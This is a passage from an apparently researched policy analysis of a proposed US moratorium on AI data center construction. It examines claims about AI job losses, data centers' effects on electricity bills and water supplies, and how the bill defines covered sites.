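| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the pace of development |

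The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the slowdown in AI that Sanders called for. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the "inputs" used to develop them, which could presumably include computing power. These limits would slow AI more directly than stopping construction, and a company could keep building data centers for other work. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. It also had only one Republican sponsor, and none of the three proposals had become law.

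All three are mainly about dangerous models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, they would do little to address the question Sanders had asked Congress a year earlier, which was how people would get an income if AI took their jobs.

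## Is AI taking jobs, and would a construction pause protect them?

When Sanders warned about mass unemployment in December 2025, he quoted Elon Musk and Bill Gates. His staff had estimated in an October report that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

Musk's line comes from a post on X that October. Sanders read out the claim that working would be optional on CNN, but left out the comparison that followed, to people who grow their own vegetables instead of buying them at a store. Musk was predicting plenty for everyone. He has talked of a "universal high income" but hasn't explained who would pay for it, so Sanders's question about how people would get an income remains unanswered.

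The Gates quotation is less reliable. On *The Tonight Show* in February 2025, Jimmy Fallon asked Gates whether we would still need humans, and he replied, "Not for most things." Headline writers expanded this into a full sentence, which Sanders read out as Gates's own words. Gates did say that making things, moving things and growing food would become solved problems "over time". He gave no date, but Sanders's staff put it within the next decade.

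### How Sanders's staff reached 97 million jobs

The estimate comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff. The staff asked OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) whether, within ten years, technology could take over each of the 15,638 tasks that a federal catalogue lists for 774 occupations. The possible ratings were not at all, with a human involved, in part, or completely.

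The staff combined the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the result into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. For fast food and counter workers, for example, the percentage was 89%, or 3.3 million jobs. The total for all occupations was 97 million, nearly two-thirds of the jobs in the country.

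The weakest step is turning a task rating into a number of lost jobs. Suppose software can do half of an accountant's work. Her firm might employ half as many accountants, or it might keep them all and take on more clients, perhaps by cutting its prices. The staff's method allows only for the first outcome, and it leaves out what the technology costs, how quickly employers adopt it and any new jobs it creates. The staff don't report checking GPT-4.1's ratings against anything that had already happened, so there is little reason to trust a ten-year forecast based on them.

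It also seems odd that the model predicted job losses for 81% of freight and warehouse laborers but only 54% of software developers, since AI has so far been much better at writing code than at lifting boxes. Four of the five biggest predicted losses were in fast food, warehouses and shops. Replacing most of those jobs would take cheap, capable robots as well as more computing power.

The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their total one potential future. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, has a much lower figure. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) in shrinking occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. They thought the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of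 the workers who had to move could do so with little or no retraining.

The staff also listed layoffs at large companies next to those companies' statements about AI, but this doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs. UPS, for instance, planned to cut 20,000 jobs in 2025 largely because it would carry far fewer packages for Amazon.

### Few layoffs, less hiring

Economists call a job "exposed" if AI could do or speed up much of the work. An employer with exposed jobs may lay people off, stop replacing those who leave, or change nothing. By the end of 2026, there was little evidence of mass layoffs but somewhat better evidence of reduced hiring.

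*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Three percent of the American workforce is still about five million people. The survey could also miss some losses, because workers don't always know why they lost a job and can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised.

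Employers' reports were similar. The Census Bureau asks a very large sample of businesses how AI has affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier. This is good evidence against a large effect on employment up to February 2026, but AI improved a lot during 2026.

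The strongest sign of trouble is in hiring. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005 to 2019 trend predicted (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said the gap came from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

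RAISE US exists to help workers, so it has a reason to find that they need help. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so it is hardly opposed to the industry (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend chosen. Earlier in 2026, Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, estimated twice as many missing jobs in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which used the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and grouped white-collar industries differently. A forecaster who expected white-collar growth to slow anyway would get a smaller gap, or none.

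It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Levanon argues that temporary causes should fade, but the gap kept widening through early 2026 across finance, professional services and information. He points out that information, the sector closest to tech, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap.

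That is a reasonable argument for a lasting cause. But while AI may explain much of the recent widening, it can't explain much of the initial fall. White-collar employment started falling in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. As late as that September, only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Federal Reserve, meanwhile, had raised interest rates from near zero to about 5% in little more than a year.

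### Young workers and call centers

If AI is reducing hiring, it should affect beginners first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* using monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping people do it.

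A 2026 update of the payroll study put the shortfall at 19%, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure applies to a small group. About 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them work in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be roughly a million jobs, or less than 1% of total employment. That would be serious for people leaving college but hard to see in national figures.

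Other researchers blame remote work for young people's trouble finding white-collar jobs. Axios reported on two papers that make this case, one by economists at Warwick, the London School of Economics and the Ellison Institute of Technology. Their explanation is plausible, since beginners are harder to train over video calls. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after leaving out jobs that people can do remotely, so remote work probably isn't the whole explanation.

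Studies of workers of all ages have mostly found no effect on employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) sorted 321 occupations by their exposure to AI, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It found no detectable change in employment through 2025, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, and low-paid workers lost the most. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm whose funds own data centers, though their wage result doesn't favor the industry. The wage result conflicts with the payroll study, which found that employers mainly adjusted the number of jobs, not pay. In October the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

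Call centers are a clearer case, because chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a decline. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared and then fell behind, though interest rates or a weak economy should have hurt both.

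Half of the call center workers in those countries who changed occupation moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only about 11% moved to better-paid work in fields such as technical support or software.

Even here the decline is much slower than Sanders's staff predicted. Their model projected that 83% of American customer service representatives would lose their jobs in ten years. At the same pace, a fall of 5.3% in under three years would reach around 20% in a decade, though Revelio Labs found that the decline was speeding up. The Philippines, a center of the business, was still adding outsourcing jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), but that count includes much work besides answering calls.

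AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career and has begun to shrink call centers. It had not caused anything close to mass unemployment by late 2026. But Sanders was talking about the future, and employment data can't rule out that much better AI will do far more damage.

### How a halt might save jobs

Sanders presented the moratorium as a way to protect workers, but a halt to construction would leave existing data centers running. A company that has replaced its call center staff with a chatbot could keep using the chatbot, and a law firm that has stopped hiring junior staff would have no new reason to resume.

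A halt could still protect some jobs by making AI more expensive. If demand for computing power kept growing and supply didn't, prices would rise, and some employers would find people cheaper. The effect would depend on the job. Suppose a call center agent costs $20 an hour and handles ten calls, or $2 a call, and a chatbot handles one for 10 cents. Even if the chatbot's price rose tenfold, it would cost half as much as the agent. Higher prices would protect jobs more where the work takes AI much more computing power, such as software projects that keep an AI system running for hours.

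AI companies would also have to ration computing power. They would probably cut back free services first, because an employer saving a $90,000 salary can pay far more than someone using a free chatbot. A halt might therefore reduce the time lonely teenagers spend with chatbots, another of Sanders's worries, before it saved many office jobs.

A halt could protect more jobs if it slowed AI development and so delayed the next generation of models, or if it gave Congress time to protect workers. Sanders's bill makes worker protections a condition for ending the halt. But if high interest rates or remote work caused most of the missing white-collar jobs, stopping data centers wouldn't bring those jobs back.

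Some policies would help workers more directly than a moratorium. Besides a shorter working week, the committee staff's October report proposed better unemployment insurance, a rule that companies must report layoffs caused by automation, and severance paid in company shares to workers who lose their jobs to AI. It didn't propose a moratorium. The staff also pointed to protections that unions had already won. Dockworkers' contracts limit job losses from automation, and video game testers at a Microsoft subsidiary negotiated rules on AI.

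Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A long moratorium could make that plan harder to fund, because slower AI progress would mean smaller gains.

### What a halt would cost: the Saline campus

The Saline Township campus in Michigan shows roughly what a community would gain or lose. The table below uses Governor Whitmer's job figures. The project's full cost is harder to determine, so the table assumes the same cost per gigawatt as Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene campus.

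| Measure | Saline campus | How it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Construction work | 7,500 worker-years | 2,500 jobs, if each lasts three years |
| Permanent work | 450 worker-years every year | About 17 years to match the construction work |
| Permanent jobs for the power used | About one per 3 megawatts | 1,400 megawatts divided by 450 jobs |
| Total cost, including computers | About $37 billion | $32 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, scaled up to 1.4 |
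| Cost per permanent job | About $83 million | $37 billion divided by 450 jobs |
| Settlement benefits for the township | About $14 million | 14 times its annual budget, but under 0.05% of the project's cost |

Data centers typically create very few permanent jobs for the money invested. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical data center there employed about 50 people full-time, around half of them contractors, after as many as 1,500 had worked on building it. Whitmer's forecast of further jobs elsewhere in the county depends on guesses about how much workers and suppliers will spend locally, and it will be hard to check even afterwards.

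The local tax revenue can be much more impressive. Michigan taxes property on about half its market value, and one mill is a tax of $1 per $1,000 of that amount. If only $2 billion of the Saline campus were taxable, each mill would bring in $1 million a year, as much as the township's annual budget. In Virginia, the auditors found that data centers provided up to 31% of local revenue in counties and cities with an established industry, though less than 1% in others. Under a moratorium on new construction, a county that already relies on this money would keep it but lose any growth it had planned for.

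State governments often do worse, because they exempt data centers from so much tax. Michigan exempts data center equipment from its 6% sales and use tax if the owner invests at least $250 million and creates at least 30 jobs. If two-thirds of the Saline campus's cost went on qualifying equipment, the exemption would be worth about $1.5 billion, or $3.3 million for each permanent job. Michigan wouldn't necessarily have collected that money otherwise, since the developer might have gone to another state. But Virginia's auditors estimated that their state's similar exemption had returned only 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it cost. A halt could even save money for states with such exemptions.

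A halt would have a larger effect on construction work. At Saline's ratio of jobs per gigawatt, building the 15 to 25 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected the United States to add for AI by late 2027 would require about 27,000 to 45,000 construction jobs, and running it would require another 5,000 to 8,000 permanent ones. These figures exclude power plants, chip factories and other suppliers, so the full loss would be larger. But some builders would find other work, because contractors had been struggling to hire electricians and other skilled workers.

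These numbers are small next to the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. If a moratorium brought back just 3% of them, it would make up for all 45,000 lost construction jobs. But the construction losses would be almost certain and would begin within months, while nobody has shown that a moratorium would bring back even 3% of the white-collar jobs.

### The building trades

Construction unions have generally backed data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions, the main federation of construction unions in the United States and Canada, sees them as a source of well-paid work and apprenticeships, as long as contractors use union labor. Almost all construction jobs are temporary, and critics often dismiss them for that reason, but an electrician makes a career by moving from one site to the next. A national moratorium would stop the next data center as well as the current one.

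Sanders has spent his career fighting for union jobs, but his proposal would take work away from electricians and pipefitters now. He hopes it would later protect office workers, drivers and call center staff, many of whom have no union.

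## Do data centers raise electricity bills and strain water supplies?

On CNN, Sanders blamed data centers for rising electric bills. He was right about the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, where planned data centers have pushed up the price of keeping enough power plants available. Nationally, evidence through 2024 shows little effect on household bills, or even a small saving. That may not last, because new power plants have become much more expensive and slower to build. Data centers use very little of the nation's water, though one large site can strain a small town's supply.

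### How a data center changes other people's bills

*Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), a guide from the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board, divides an electric bill into two main parts: supply, which is the cost of the electricity itself, and delivery, which is the cost of getting it to the house. A large new data center can raise both.

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In regional markets, the last plant they need generally sets the price for all of them. A data center draws power day and night, so it tends to raise that price for everyone who buys from the same market. If the extra plants burn natural gas, it can raise the price of gas too. This effect is probably small so far, because data centers accounted for only about 2% of US gas use in 2024, as Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate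 in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*

Some regions also have a capacity market, an auction in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. If the operator expects much more demand and few new plants, the auction price can jump. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

A data center may need new power lines and substations. Utilities usually recover the cost of shared equipment from all their customers over decades. If the data center closes early or never opens, the other customers may have to cover its share. The same can happen with a power plant that a utility builds for a data center.

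A new data center can also lower bills, because much of what a utility spends is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward that cost, plus fuel. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility can serve it with its existing equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new equipment, the average stays at 10 cents, and if it spends more, everyone's rate goes up.

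Whether data centers raise electricity bills therefore depends on how much spare capacity a grid has and what new equipment costs. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, puts the cost of gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt. It also reports that by early 2026 some estimates for new plants had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt.

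### What one household pays in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It prices capacity in dollars per megawatt-day, the cost of keeping one megawatt available for one day. Each household pays according to its share of peak demand. *Understanding Changes to Your Capacity Charge*, a customer guide from the Chicago-area utility ComEd, includes an example of a household with a share of 2.51 kilowatts, or 0.00251 megawatts.

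| Year starting in June | PJM auction price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost for the sample household |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.18 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $20.32 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $24.79 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $25.11 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $24.47 |

The price rose by $300.25 per megawatt-day between the 2024 and 2026 years. Multiplying that by 0.00251 megawatts and 30 days gives an increase of $22.61 a month.

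Utilities' figures are close to this. ComEd calculates $20.94 a month for the same household for the year starting in June 2025. Maryland's People's Counsel, who represents the state's residential customers, estimated increases of $10.43 to $20.81 a month between the 2024 and 2026 years, depending on the utility (Lapp, 2026). Baltimore's increase was $16.49 before credits. It was lower partly because Baltimore's price had started at $73.00, as PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) shows.

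Data centers caused about half of the sample household's bill increase. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction for the 2026 year without the large new loads in the forecast, which are mostly data centers. Lahvis and colleagues report that including these loads raised the auction's total cost by 82.1% but the capacity PJM bought by only 0.7%. Without them, the price would have been about $182 and the household would have paid about $11 a month less. The other half of the increase had several causes, including the retirement of old plants and a decision to hold more capacity in reserve.

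The monitor changed only demand and held everything else constant. If prices had stayed lower, some owners might have closed more old plants, so the true effect of data centers could be somewhat smaller. Still, PJM expects data centers to account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four capacity auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Customers will pay less than that, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the full auction price for all their capacity.

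Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for sites that companies had not yet built, Utility Dive reported. A moratorium could therefore lower auction prices long before the canceled sites would have opened, if PJM removed them from its forecast. But the savings would be slow to reach households, because PJM has already held its main auctions for the period up to May 2029.

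A price cap has kept bills from rising further. PJM agreed on it with the region's governors, and federal regulators approved it. In July 2026 the price reached the cap of $325. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and as much as $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At the Chicago price, the sample household would have paid another $34 a month.

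High prices have so far mostly benefited the owners of existing power plants, though they are meant to attract new ones. The July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, leaving PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target (PJM, 2026). A data center can open within two or three years, while a new gas plant in PJM has taken an average of 7.4 years just to get from its application to a grid connection agreement.

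Capacity is only one part of the cost of power. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM's total wholesale costs for the year so far had risen by 46%, to $56.7 billion. The data centers' 9% share is about $5 billion, which would explain less than a third of the increase even if all of it were new. So bills in the region would have risen in 2026 even without data centers, though not by as much.

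### What the studies found elsewhere

The average American household paid 33% more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2019, but most of the increase was due to general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price across all customers, including businesses, was 3% higher, according to Utility Dive (2026), which used figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center.

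Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that prices tended to fall in states where demand grew and rise in states where it shrank. Its *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) reports that having many data centers didn't seem to change this pattern, but cites PJM as evidence that the past may be a poor guide. Developers also prefer states with cheap power, so states with many data centers could have low prices even if data centers raise bills.

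Watten and colleagues tried to get around that problem by using the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would go. Data centers need long-distance internet cables, which tend to follow interstate highways. The researchers assumed that, after accounting for population and the size of the economy, the 1947 map has no other link to today's electricity prices. Two of them work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities.

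They concluded that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the effect was about half as large. A simpler comparison that did not use the highway map showed an effect close to zero.

This is decent evidence that data centers didn't raise most people's bills before 2025, but much weaker evidence about what has happened since. The data stop before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. The method also compares states with others in the same region, so it could easily miss a shared increase, and a PJM auction can raise prices in 13 states at once. The researchers warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

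*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models which power plants run in each hour. It estimates that existing data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 3% to 5% on average nationwide, and by much more near the biggest clusters. If companies build the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily, wholesale prices could rise by 50% by 2028.

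Both results can be true. Kay and colleagues measured the wholesale price of power, which rises when more expensive plants have to run. Watten and colleagues measured what households pay in total, including their share of the fixed costs. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, a 4% increase in the wholesale price adds only 2% to the bill, and sharing the cost of the wires with a new customer could cancel that out. A 50% increase would add 25%, which would be much harder to offset.

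Studies of smaller areas have found modest increases. In California, wholesale prices at a point on the grid rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, in the year after the first data center opened there, according to *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. The increase came from congestion, which occurs when local lines can't carry enough cheap power from elsewhere. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, cites Georgia Tech economists who found that rates rose slightly after a county got its first data center. Residential prices rose by about 3.6% where the utility covered only a few counties, which makes the effect easier to isolate.

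The most detailed forecast is for Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced in the state, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 more a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase would come from wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines.

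In the model, allowing developers to build gas plants next to the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. The increase rose to 1.87 cents if the data centers didn't help pay for the transmission lines. Companies rarely build everything they announce, but even a quarter of the announced capacity produced 60% of the wholesale increase in the model.

Location also mattered. Without new power plants or transmission lines, adding 5 gigawatts of data centers in Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a summer. Adding the same amount near Childress, a small town in northwest Texas with weak grid connections, would leave 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet.

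Results also differ between states because utilities get their power in different ways. In New Jersey, Maryland and Illinois, utilities buy it on the market, so they pass a jump in the auction price almost directly on to customers. New Jersey's average bill rose by 17% to 20% in 2025. In much of the South, utilities own their power plants and regulators set the rates, so customers there worry more about paying for plants that a data center may stop needing. California had little data center growth but some of the country's biggest price increases, largely because of wildfire costs.

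Blocking a local data center does little to hold down local bills when states share an electricity market. Sherman makes this point to Illinois residents, who share capacity costs with people in a dozen other states. Maryland has the same problem, since most of the data centers that raise its bills are outside the state. Lapp also says the effects of data centers on Maryland customers include about $2 billion in regional transmission costs assigned to the state. As far as bills are concerned, Sanders had a good reason to want a national halt rather than leave the matter to towns.

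### Meta's data center in Louisiana

Sanders said that Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. That is about right for the first stage but too low for the full plan. Meta expects about 2 gigawatts to be running by 2030. At full power all year, that would use 17.5 terawatt-hours, about three times the roughly 5.7 terawatt-hours that the utility Entergy sells in New Orleans each year. In July 2026, Meta announced that it would expand the campus to 5 gigawatts by around 2032. At that size, it could use more than seven times as much electricity as the city.

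Entergy is building three gas plants to supply Meta's Louisiana campus. Meta's power contract runs for 15 years, but gas plants usually last 30 or more. If Meta left when the contract ended, Entergy would need to find other buyers for the power or ask its remaining customers to pay for the plants. Filings from June 2025 suggested that other customers would also pay about $470 million for related infrastructure. Entergy argues that large customers help cover its fixed costs. In March 2026, it said its data center agreements, including some outside Louisiana, would save customers $5 billion.

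The company could be right if Meta stays for decades, because Meta would then pay for equipment that everyone uses. But Louisiana's households carry much of the risk that Meta leaves sooner. Meta doesn't own most of the site, and its first lease, which starts in 2029, lasts only four years. However, Meta can renew for up to 20 and has guaranteed the bonds that paid for construction.

### Making the companies pay

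Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal published data center companies' replies to their December letters on 22 January 2026. Google said it was committed to paying for all the electricity it used and "contributing to other costs associated with growth", which leaves open how much it would contribute. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix supported separate rates for data centers, an idea Google had called discriminatory in December 2024.

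None of the companies told the senators what they pay for power, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026). Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether a data center covers its costs. Senator Van Hollen had already introduced a bill to make data centers pay for the energy infrastructure they need.

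President Trump, who had done a lot to speed up construction, made a similar demand on 12 January, saying he never wanted Americans to pay higher electric bills because of data centers and technology companies had to pay their own way. The next day, Microsoft promised to ask utilities for rates high enough to cover its costs. On 4 March, seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers.

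Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules. All buyers in the auction pay the same price, so a company can pay its own capacity charge in full and still raise the price for households. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

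PJM moved partway toward this in August. Its plan, which it sent to federal regulators, would require new customers of 50 megawatts or more to secure their own capacity or accept power cuts when the grid is under stress, starting in June 2027. PJM would exclude customers without their own capacity from the demand that sets the auction price. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, welcomed the plan on behalf of the Citizens Utility Board but noted that it relies heavily on the states. For example, data centers could claim compensation for the cuts, and states would decide who pays it. PJM pointed out that the companies' pledge obliges them to waive this compensation.

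The plan would address only part of the problem, because data centers that accept cuts would still use power the rest of the time. Lahvis and colleagues expect this to raise the ordinary price of electricity throughout the year.

States have more control over delivery costs and the plants their own utilities build. Many now have special rates, called large-load tariffs, that make a data center pay for most of the power it reserves even if it uses much less. In Ohio, the utility AEP can charge new data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40 still pays for 85. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also pursued minimum bills or long contracts. In 2026 Maryland lowered the threshold for its tariff from 100 megawatts to 25 and told regulators to charge data centers for the transmission and capacity costs they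 cause.

Tariffs like these protect well against the risk that a data center leaves early, as long as the contract lasts about as long as the equipment. They do much less to hold down market prices, which have been or would be the larger part of the problem in PJM and Texas.

A moratorium would keep new AI data centers from adding to electricity demand while power plants and lines caught up, which should help most in PJM. Sanders's bill also makes protection from higher electric bills one condition for ending the halt. But a national halt would apply equally to places with power to spare, where a new data center might lower bills. Requiring data centers to bring their own power would be a more precise remedy, though it would also slow construction considerably because new gas turbines are hard to get.

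### Water: small nationally, sometimes large locally

Berkeley Lab estimated in a 2024 report to Congress that US data centers of all kinds directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is about 48 million gallons a day, which is a little over 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply and about one-thirtieth of what American golf courses use.

Power plants and hydroelectric reservoirs also lose water while generating electricity for data centers, another 211 billion gallons by the laboratory's estimate. The environmental groups that wrote to Congress in December 2025 seem to have counted this water too. They forecast that data centers would use as much water as 18.5 million households. If each household uses 100 gallons a day indoors, that is about three times the laboratory's combined total. The comparison is fair as a measure of volume, but most of that water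 would not come from the towns where the data centers are.

Local supplies are a more serious concern. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt data center cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore lose nearly a million gallons a day, about as much as 3,000 households use indoors and outdoors. A big city could supply that easily, but a small town might need new wells or a new treatment plant. The data center's demand would also peak on hot days, when everyone else needs more water.

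In The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 were in areas where demand for water was already high. Some of those areas have plenty of treated wastewater, which works well for cooling, but others depend on rivers or groundwater that are running low.

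Construction can also affect nearby wells. A couple in Newton County, Georgia, said their well filled with sediment after Meta began building a data center nearby. Meta commissioned a study that concluded its site was unlikely to be the cause. Such disputes are hard to settle because few homeowners test their wells before construction starts.

Air-cooled chillers would avoid most of this water use, but they need more electricity than evaporative towers, and they need the most on hot afternoons, when the grid is often closest to its limit. In PJM, they could therefore add to the peak demand that sets capacity prices. A dry town with a strong grid would usually benefit from requiring chillers, but a town with plenty of water and a strained grid might reasonably prefer evaporative towers.

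## What would the moratorium bill do?

The Moratorium Act would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the United States, including work already under way, from the day it became law. The halt would last until Congress passed a law ending it. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean every country.

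Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill on 25 March 2026, and Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 4214. Ocasio-Cortez introduced her version, H.R. 9442, in the House on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* that the two bills are identical.

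Much of the short bill consists of findings, the part where Congress explains why it is acting. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists warnings about AI from Musk, Hinton and others, gives the net worth of those who are billionaires, and repeats the doubtful Gates quotation from Sanders's video. The findings are almost entirely about jobs, surveillance and the survival of humanity. One mentions the electricity that Meta's Louisiana campus will use, but none mentions household bills or water.

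### Which data centers it covers

The bill would count a site as an AI data center if it met either of two tests. The first covers sites of any size used for "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The second applies whatever the site's computers are used for. It requires a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, plus either the ability to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cooling that brings liquid to individual components or submerges them.

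Neighboring sites under common ownership or control would count as one, so a developer could not avoid the physical test by splitting a 60-megawatt campus into four 15-megawatt buildings. The bill also combines "otherwise connected sites". Companies have begun to link distant campuses by fiber-optic cable to train a single model, and a regulator might argue that such campuses are one site.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes the bill as covering data centers of 20 megawatts or more. But under the first test, a much smaller site could count if it ran AI "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Scale could mean the number of chips, the computing power used to train a model or the number of people using it. The bill also doesn't define an AI model or direct any agency to write detailed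 rules, so a bank that screens every payment with fraud-detection software might have to go to court to find out whether its computers counted.

The physical test is clearer but covers a lot besides AI. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud and business data centers can also exceed 20 megawatts and have 20-kilowatt racks. A large Bitcoin mine that cools its machines in tanks of liquid would count too. The bill also has no exemption for government computers, so it would apparently cover El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer in California that draws about 30 megawatts and that the government uses for nuclear weapons research.

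The rack threshold is reasonable because it falls between the typical rack, at just under 9 kilowatts, and the AI racks that draw over 100. But the phrase "a single server rack" is a problem, because a hall full of ordinary racks might meet the threshold if it could supply 20 kilowatts to just one of them.

The table applies the bill to three invented sites and to a common job at an existing one.

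| Case | Use test | Physical test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW site for training AI | Met, if this is "at scale" | Not met, because it is under 20 MW | Covered |
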